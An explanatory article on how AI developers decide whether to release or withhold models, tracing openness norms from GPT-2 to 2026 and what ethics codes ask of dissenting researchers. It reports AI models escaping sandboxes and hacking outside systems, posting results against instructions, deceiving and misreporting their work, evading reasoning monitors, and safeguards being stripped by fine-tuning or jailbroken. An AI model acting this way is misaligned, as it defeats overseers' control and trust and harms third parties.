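# Whistleblowing and professional norms on releasing or withholding AI models

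## What does it mean to publish or withhold an AI model, and who decides?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models decide who may use each model and on what terms. Some put the whole model online for anyone to download. Others sell access and keep the model on their own servers, and some models never leave the company that built them. The researchers who build the models do not always agree with these decisions. Some have objected that a model was being released too early, others that their employer was withholding work the public ought to see, and a few have taken their objections to journalists or regulators. To understand these disputes, it helps to know what a company hands over when it releases a model and who inside the company decides.

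### Weights, and access to them

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and predicts what text should come next. The weights start out random, and training makes many small adjustments to them until the predictions improve. Everything the model has learned is in the weights. The code that runs the calculation is short by comparison, and much of it is common knowledge in the field.

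A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. With enough computing power, they can also run the model without asking its developer, and can change how it behaves by training it further on examples they choose (fine-tuning). A customer who uses the same model through the company's servers has much less control over it. The customer sends a question, and the company's machines compute the answer and send it back.

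The difference is clearest in safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing or helping with harm. Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. The rest are in separate software that screens questions and answers. Someone running their own copy can leave out that software and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that the developer does not see this happen.

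An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release, whether it sells access to the model or keeps it private. A closed model can still have a huge number of users, as the models behind ChatGPT do.

### From internal use to full publication

Developers can choose among several arrangements between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the usual reference for this idea, sorts the systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A slightly simpler version with five steps covers current practice. What the developer can still monitor, change or take back depends on the step.

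The range begins with internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. In principle, the developer has complete control over the model. It can log everything the model does, retrain it or switch it off, and at the extreme, as Solaiman notes, only a select group inside the company knows that the model exists. But employees still use the model to write code and run experiments, sometimes in versions without the usual refusals. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, an unreleased model posted its test results on a public website despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI took the model down, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. In the other, models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database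 belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such events to a test flight in which a new aircraft falls on people who were never passengers.

The next option is to give access only to selected partners. Zhang recounts that Anthropic did this with its Mythos model, which it kept from general release over cybersecurity concerns. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer knows who each user is, can monitor what they do and can revoke their access, but it cannot easily tell whether a partner is sharing a password or a screen. Control is much weaker if partners receive the weights themselves, since any of them can pass the file on. Leaks can also disrupt a cautious release plan. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, and Solaiman records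 that the weights leaked 12 days later.

A developer can then open access to everyone, usually for a fee, through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. The developer no longer knows its users well, but it can still record their requests and limit how many they make. It can also tighten a filter for every user at once, ban a customer, or withdraw the model, though it can't take back answers already given, and those answers reveal some information about the model. Solaiman mentions that outsiders worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API.

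When a developer releases downloadable weights, it gives up nearly all of this control. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch to it, recall the existing copies, or see what people do with them. Zhang draws the main boundary of the range here because the developer can reverse every earlier step. Large models need expensive hardware, so far fewer people can run one than can download it, though anyone with money can rent the machines.

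Some developers go further and publish the training code and data along with the weights. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, did this with its language model BLOOM. Publishing the weights already ends the developer's control over the model itself. The code and data also let outsiders examine what went into the model and build another like it.

In a staged release, a developer moves along this range by widening access in steps and watching for harm between them. The standard early example is OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Staged release gives a developer a chance to stop, but only until the weights are published.

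### Papers, weights and safety information

So far "release" has meant releasing the model, but a company can also disclose findings from research on the model and safety information, such as test results, known flaws and records of incidents. It can disclose any one of the three without the others. The findings may appear in a paper, and developers often gather the safety information in a system card, a report published with the model.

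In May 2026 OpenAI publicised an unreleased model's achievements in mathematics but withheld its weights. According to Transformer, the company disclosed the unauthorised posting at least ten weeks after it happened, and had not mentioned any misbehaviour when it announced the mathematics results. OpenAI published much more of the safety information at release for GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model it released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's admissions that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

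A researcher can want to publish some parts of a project and withhold others. Someone who has found a way round a model's safeguards may want to publish the finding so that other developers can fix the same flaw, and still think that releasing the weights would be reckless. Different people often decide whether to publish a paper and whether to release a model. Papers go through publication review, a company's internal approval process for its researchers' disclosures, while models go through a separate safety process. The two decisions still overlap because, as Solaiman points out, a technical paper with enough detail about training helps others reproduce the model, including people with bad intentions. Companies also withhold such details for commercial reasons.

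### How a large company decides

A release decision is a developer's choice of who gets what kind of access to a model, and when. At large companies, it usually starts from a published safety framework, where the company states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and most such risk management remained voluntary.

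OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties a model's release to tests of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In the biological and chemical category, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. It is Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified the safeguards for a Critical model.

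A company must add protections when a model crosses a threshold, but it may still release the model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and released it with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. Three months earlier, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* had reported that OpenAI was revising the framework and had paused internal work on Astra until stricter security was in place.

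The tests leave plenty of room for judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, describes the company's decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as holistic. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

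After a model is tested, OpenAI staff prepare one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, reads both reports, estimates the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Senior executives can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

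Most of the duties in the 2025 framework applied when a model was released. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI moved some of them earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out three stages for a model: research, use by employees and use by outsiders. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the model runs in isolated environments with no live internet connection, while teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of them. Once employees start using the model, it may have access to the wider internet and to the company's internal messages and code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on real-time monitoring.

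OpenAI has also begun to ask for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In principle, it requires a team to argue that going ahead is safe, not just report that no test raised an alarm. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as in those older industries. OpenAI also wrote that determinations under the November process "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which allows some to go unreviewed.

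The process can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. Jackson argued that governments should have the power to assess models and decide, because a company earns money by having the best model on sale and some customers were already promising to switch to a competitor. In OpenAI's favour, it cancelled the launch at its own expense, and a developer usually understands its system better than anyone else does. Solaiman accepts that last point but adds that one organisation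 rarely has the range of expertise needed to judge a model's effects on everyone else.

OpenAI is better documented than most AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. Companies tended to write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The study graded only documents, and companies may well do better in practice. Still, an employee who thinks a release is a mistake may not be able to find out whom they have to persuade.

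### Four ways to object

Suppose an engineer tests a model before release and finds that it gives a novice serious help with a pathogen, but the report to the executives leaves the result out. The engineer can raise the matter inside the company, resign, speak publicly, or report to an authority such as a regulator. Whistleblowing usually means an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Only some of the engineer's options fit that definition, though people tend to call them all whistleblowing.

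Internal dissent can count as whistleblowing, for example if the engineer tells the board's safety committee about the missing result. But if the result is in the report, everyone has read it, and the engineer only thinks the executives have weighed it badly, arguing with them is ordinary professional disagreement.

Resignation does not count as whistleblowing by itself. It withdraws the engineer's labour and may embarrass the company, but it doesn't disclose the pathogen test to anyone. A resignation letter that describes the test does count if the engineer sends it to someone who can act on it.

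Public statements are harder to classify. An employee who says the industry is moving too fast is expressing an opinion that outsiders also express. Publishing the omitted result would disclose a danger, and most people would call that whistleblowing too, because a newspaper cannot order a company to stop but can reach people who can. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes a borderline case. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests, and that colleagues were debating whether to keep future ones inside the laboratories. This was inside information about a possible danger, but the companies had already disclosed some of the trouble, and the debate was not wrongdoing.

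Reporting the missing result to a regulator is the clearest of the four cases, provided the regulator can act. California requires the largest developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Transformer found that a single adviser there reviews the summaries, and that the state has no power to make a company change course based on them.

The same test applies to objections that a company is withholding too much. A researcher who thinks the company should publish a model's weights is usually disagreeing about policy, but would have grounds for whistleblowing if the company had buried evidence that a product is dangerous, even if that evidence had nothing to do with the weights.

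## How did AI research move from publishing by default to withholding?

For most of the 2010s, anyone could read the important results in machine learning for free, and could often download the code. Researchers fought for this access. In 2001, forty editorial board members of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned because its publisher restricted access to papers, and they backed a free online journal instead. In 2018, more than 3,000 researchers pledged to boycott a new subscription journal from the publisher of *Nature*. By then, most authors posted their papers online as preprints, which are free copies released before or without peer review.

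Companies adopted the academic habit of publishing research, partly because they were hiring academics who wanted to keep doing so. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In November 2018 Google released the weights of BERT, then one of the best language models. Other researchers could check such work by rerunning it, and few people thought the models of the time could do much harm.

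### OpenAI's promise of openness

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and explicitly committed to the field's practice of publishing openly. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It said it could put the public first because it had no need to make money for shareholders.

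OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, did not expect it to stay this open. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, he emailed his co-founders about an article that criticised open AI research (email transcribed in Sdan, 2024). He argued that if an AI could at some point improve very suddenly, and a safe one is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Elon Musk, then co-chair, replied "Yup".

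The email became public in March 2024, after Musk sued OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published it to show that Musk had agreed to less openness, but the main text of its post left out a remark Sutskever had put in brackets. UPI (2024) quoted the remark, which said that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". So OpenAI's leaders had a safety reason for becoming secretive later and a practical one for staying open in the meantime.

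OpenAI also told the public some of this. On its website, when it had 60 staff, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It did not give competition or revenue as a reason to publish less.

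### GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on that clause ten months later. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI had trained four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, but released only the smallest, with 124 million, and a technical paper. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts.

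OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other groups could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to agree on how to publish such work before a more dangerous model came along.

Machine-learning researchers and policy specialists reacted differently, according to a retrospective by CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University. Many of the researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract press coverage, and many complained that they could not replicate or verify the work without the model. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, made both criticisms in public. The policy specialists mostly approved. They thought GPT-2 was a good occasion to start working out norms, even if the model itself was not especially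 risky.

The day after the announcement, the teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The post left open whether OpenAI should have released the model, but made the case for release because few people had yet done so with much thought. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued against release. It responded to critics' point that society had coped with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

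It is hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to generate hype. The refusal to release it drew far more attention than the model's abilities did, as CSET noted. But OpenAI had already said in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and it was not selling GPT-2.

The complaint about verification had more substance, and several people answered it by building the model themselves. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours on a copy of the largest version of GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) puts his own costs at €600 to €800, since Google lent him the computing power for free. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

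He then spent an hour talking to OpenAI staff, who did not persuade him, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute convinced him to keep the weights private. The researcher argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers would then need an established habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, including mistaken ones. This argument had little to do with GPT-2. By then Leahy also knew that his copy performed significantly worse than the original, as he reported in an *Addendum*, where he called his decision mostly symbolic.

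In August, two master's students at Brown University chose instead to publish their replication of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2* they argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could replicate the model, many others could too. They also argued that large language models were the best tools available for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help people detect it.

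OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). At each step it weighed what it had learned about misuse against how easily others could build the same model. In August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet published a full-sized copy. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI finished its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

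*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, presents the evidence on misuse. OpenAI staff watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but it had declined by mid-May. The people discussing misuse had little technical skill, and there was no sign that anyone had written code for it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals in this way.

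OpenAI's partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the larger size added little credibility. In its final announcement, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

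People could therefore misuse GPT-2, but no one appeared to be doing so on any scale. The delay can explain little of this, since three of the four versions were public by August. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the original worry "misplaced" in retrospect. He added that the episode had taught OpenAI "iterative deployment", which means releasing successively stronger models so that society can adjust to each. OpenAI also took the question of norms to the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profits that later published guidelines.

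### Paid access and secret recipes

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, a month after it withheld GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. In May 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper on its next large model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. It did not release the weights, but in June it began offering access to the model through an API.

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API. Sales would pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. In 2020 the first reason, which was commercial, and the third, which was about safety, both supported this decision. By 2024 the safety reason was much weaker, because anyone could download models much stronger than GPT-3 and keeping its weights private no longer prevented much misuse. OpenAI still did not release them. Some researchers,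 including Leahy, responded to GPT-3 by building open alternatives. In July 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained models in the style of GPT-3 and published the weights.

OpenAI stopped describing how it built its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The 98-page technical report left out the model's size, design and training data, and the computing power used. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge the next day that competition mattered more for the moment, that safety would matter more in time, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share as much as it once did. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic protested that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, which outsiders would need in order to look for sources of bias. His objection was a safety argument for a more open paper, even if the weights had to stay private.

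### LLaMA and Meta's change of course

Meta tried a compromise between publishing and withholding in February 2023. It gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. It said it was limiting access to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk beforehand.

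After the leak, Meta made its weights more widely available, and in July 2023 it let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially. Zuckerberg explained a year later that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

Zuckerberg changed his position on open release in July 2025, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta had other reasons to reconsider, since its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that spring and it was spending enormous sums to hire researchers from competitors. Zuckerberg's stated reason may well be sincere, but the change also suited a company that had begun to spend much more on its models. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from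 its new superintelligence laboratory, without releasing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta disclosed in August that a Muse model had got onto the internet during a security test and hacked another company.

Some developers still released their models' weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model close to the best American ones. Altman soon said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models closed. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that by June 2026 Chinese open-weight models held several of the top places in one large marketplace's usage rankings. Open weights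 were the subject of a public letter that July.

### Google DeepMind's papers

Google published the transformer, and its competitors built their products on it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former research scientists, who described a publication review with more stages and more people to convince, and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said they could not imagine the laboratory publishing the transformer papers today.

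DeepMind's reasons were mostly commercial. It did not want to give competitors useful ideas or make its own products look bad. One researcher said that it had blocked a paper in which Google's Gemini model compared unfavourably with GPT-4. The newspaper also heard that DeepMind had held back a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like an attack on a competitor. In that case, commercial caution kept safety information from the public. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing, and a person close to the company said that it routinely published security flaws after telling the affected developers. The newspaper's sources were mostly anonymous, and DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, so the report is better evidence that DeepMind had tightened its rules than of how much research those rules suppressed.

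OpenAI has made a small move toward publishing more. *Hello World* introduced a blog for early safety research that the company would otherwise have left unpublished. This fits the forecast in OpenAI's Charter that sharing safety work would become more important as other publishing declined.

### 2026: limited access and the June export order

Until 2026, developers mainly withheld weights and technical details, and sold access to their best models as soon as they could. In April 2026 Anthropic held back access too, keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release, as Goldstein recounts for the Council on Foreign Relations. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted the partners who received it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the model had shown "very real risks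 to cybersecurity", and he thought biological risks might soon follow.

Safety is a more convincing explanation for withholding Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2, because Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in widely used software. Withholding it also advertised how strong it was. By June, Anthropic had released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to the public.

The US government then stepped in. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) gives the fullest account. In early June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. Shortly afterwards Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models. Amodei refused, arguing that the jailbreak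 was narrow and did not justify taking the models away from everyone.

About two weeks after the executive order, the administration imposed export controls on the two models. Such controls restrict who may receive a technology and can cover foreign nationals inside the United States as well as customers abroad. Anthropic said it could not identify foreign users, or its own foreign employees, in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

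White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak that started the dispute.

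Amodei agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, and had just proposed mandatory testing for that purpose. His company objected to the process, which it wanted to be transparent and based on technical facts. Others had the same complaint. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said officials were deciding who got access company by company, with no law or oversight. A legal-technology firm with developers in Canada sued over the harm to its business. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected instead that the United States could lose its lead over China because of the restrictions.

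Officials gave national security as their reason. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and outsiders cannot tell how much the dispute influenced the decision. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations, and OpenAI did so. This makes it less likely that the administration was acting only on a grudge against Anthropic. OpenAI had planned an ordinary launch, and Altman told staff in a leaked memo that the limited release was not the company's preferred method.

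### 2026: models the companies held back themselves

In August Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, "Model 2", that seemed stronger than anything it sold, and that it had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes the company's risk report, which also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trained and never meant to sell, which suggests that it wasn't withheld as too dangerous. Staff were already using it heavily for coding and for generating data. An unreleased model can therefore still help a company build its next one, and outsiders depend on the company to explain why it wasn't released.

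OpenAI delayed its Astra model that same month because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI also paused some other work, and that Altman said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. But in early September it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

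Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. So by 2026 caution could help OpenAI keep researchers, even though Sutskever had once counted on openness to attract them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* pointed out that they had to reassure regulators and investors at once. Anthropic, meanwhile, was relaxing some of its safeguards because customers had complained that its models refused too many legitimate requests.

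On 28 September, a day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, writes that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model scored poorly on two alignment evaluations and, among other faults, did not always report accurately what it had done.

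The cancellation is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model over its behaviour, but the commercial and safety reasons for it overlap. A customer who leaves a model to work alone needs a truthful account of what it did, so a model that misreports its work is a faulty product as well as a safety problem. OpenAI also had other models to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had launched two more GPT-6 models the week before and said others would follow soon.

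Anthropic went furthest on 30 November, days after employees of both companies told Axios they were worried about releasing their strongest models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could catch up. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks, to January. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. The company kept selling the models it had already released.

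Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, and Amodei described its delays as costly. That makes the decision harder to dismiss as a commercial tactic, although a reputation for caution is also valuable to a company that sells to banks and governments. Amodei also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. If it worked, such a rule would make every developer safer. It would also stop competitors from gaining on Anthropic while it waited.

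## What do ethical codes ask of a researcher who disagrees with a release decision?

Professional organisations for engineers and scientists publish codes of ethics. Under these codes, an employee who thinks their company's decision to release a model is a mistake has some definite duties, such as reporting the danger to the people in charge. The codes largely leave the hardest decision, whether the danger justifies going outside the company, to the employee's own judgement.

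### The ACM and IEEE codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018, eight months before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. ACM (2018) puts the public good above every other consideration, but warns that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Several of the code's principles apply to release decisions.

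Principle 1.2 of the ACM code is a duty to avoid harm. ACM says that people can cause harm while carrying out assigned duties with good intentions, so an engineer can't rely only on having followed instructions. Computing professionals must report any sign that a system might cause harm. If leaders do not act on the risks, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. ACM also warns that capricious or misguided reports can do harm, so a professional should assess the situation carefully before making one.

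Principle 2.5 requires thorough evaluation of systems and their risks, and "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Reassessment is much less useful after a company has published a model's weights, because the company can do little about any problems it finds.

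Principle 1.7 of the ACM code protects confidential information, including trade secrets, research data and unpublished papers. It makes an exception for evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code. Even then, professionals should disclose the information only to "appropriate authorities", a term the code does not define. Under principle 2.3, professionals should also follow their employer's policies unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they break it.

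The code gives less help to a researcher who thinks a company is withholding too much. It encourages professionals to share technical knowledge with the public, but also tells them to respect trade secrets. Its exception to confidentiality does not cover research that is merely useful. The researcher has a stronger case if the company is hiding a danger, because principle 1.3 requires full disclosure of a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties.

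One of ACM's fictional case studies describes something close to a release decision. Quinn, a medical researcher, has built a tool that links anonymised genetic, clinical and social media records. After finding a bug, Quinn suggests publishing the code so that outsiders can look for more bugs. ACM warns that other people could use the tool to identify patients, even if the team kept its own data private. It advises the team to consult its ethics board and to consider sharing the code only on request, under restricted terms. Meta tried a similar compromise with LLaMA nearly five years later.

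The IEEE, a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, has a much shorter code. Members agree to put public safety first and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The clause does not specify whom they should tell or whether they should try internal channels first, and nothing in the code protects an employer's secrets. Read literally, the clause supports faster and wider disclosure than the ACM code. Members also promise to be realistic in their estimates and not to damage anyone's reputation or employment through false or malicious actions, so an engineer who knowingly exaggerated a test result would violate the code.

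### Conference rules and publication norms

Conferences have more influence than professional societies over what AI researchers do, because researchers build their careers on conference papers. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, began asking authors to write about their work's broader impact on society. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, told VentureBeat that the requirement might be a response to ethically questionable research at recent conferences.

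NeurIPS required impact statements for one year. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, it only encouraged them in 2021 and narrowed them to negative impacts. NeurIPS (2021) instead required a checklist, which also covered matters such as reproducibility, and kept a separate review for papers that raised ethical concerns. Reviewers' concerns could lead to rejection, but NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) reserved this for rare cases of gross violation and said the review was mainly for feedback.

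NeurIPS adopted a full code of ethics in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) argued that researchers could often reduce harm through practical steps, including "more purposeful dissemination" of models and datasets. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that control their use, and those who release research artefacts should make available what outsiders need to examine them, such as model weights.

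These two clauses conflict when a model is dangerous, because authors can't control how people use published weights. Authors could satisfy both by giving the weights to vetted auditors. If that isn't possible, the code does not specify which clause takes priority.

The Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI had taken the question of norms after GPT-2, addressed researchers, their managers and conferences together. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

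1. Researchers should report each paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power used.
2. They should make it normal to discuss those consequences with colleagues.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early in a project.
4. They should commend researchers who identify harmful ones.
5. Conferences and journals should judge how well authors have considered consequences.
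6. They should use a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish.

The fourth recommendation is the most relevant to someone who disagrees with an employer. The Partnership on AI observed that researchers may keep quiet about risks because they fear losing funding or a publication, or provoking a public backlash, and it wanted managers to change those incentives. It also acknowledged that the field had no consensus, since some researchers thought the consequences of their work were outside their job, and that its own proposals could make scientific inquiry less open.

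### An engineer with a week to object

Suppose an engineer tests a model's safeguards and concludes that they don't meet the company's threshold for release. Her managers think she has misread the results and plan to release the model next week.

The researcher should first check her work, because ACM warns about misguided reports and her managers may know things she doesn't, such as the results of other tests or plans for an extra filter. If she still believes the model fails, ACM's principles 1.2 and 2.5 require her to report it to people who can act, whether or not she expects to persuade them. At a company like OpenAI, that could mean the internal safety group and then the board committee that oversees it. She can also refuse to work on the release, because ACM makes a professional's own ethical judgement the final guide in deciding whether to accept an assignment.

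If the executives hear her out and release the model anyway, her next step depends on whether they are breaking a rule. If the company's safety framework forbids releasing a model that fails the threshold, her test results are evidence that the company is violating its own regulations, and principle 1.7 allows her to take the results to an appropriate authority.

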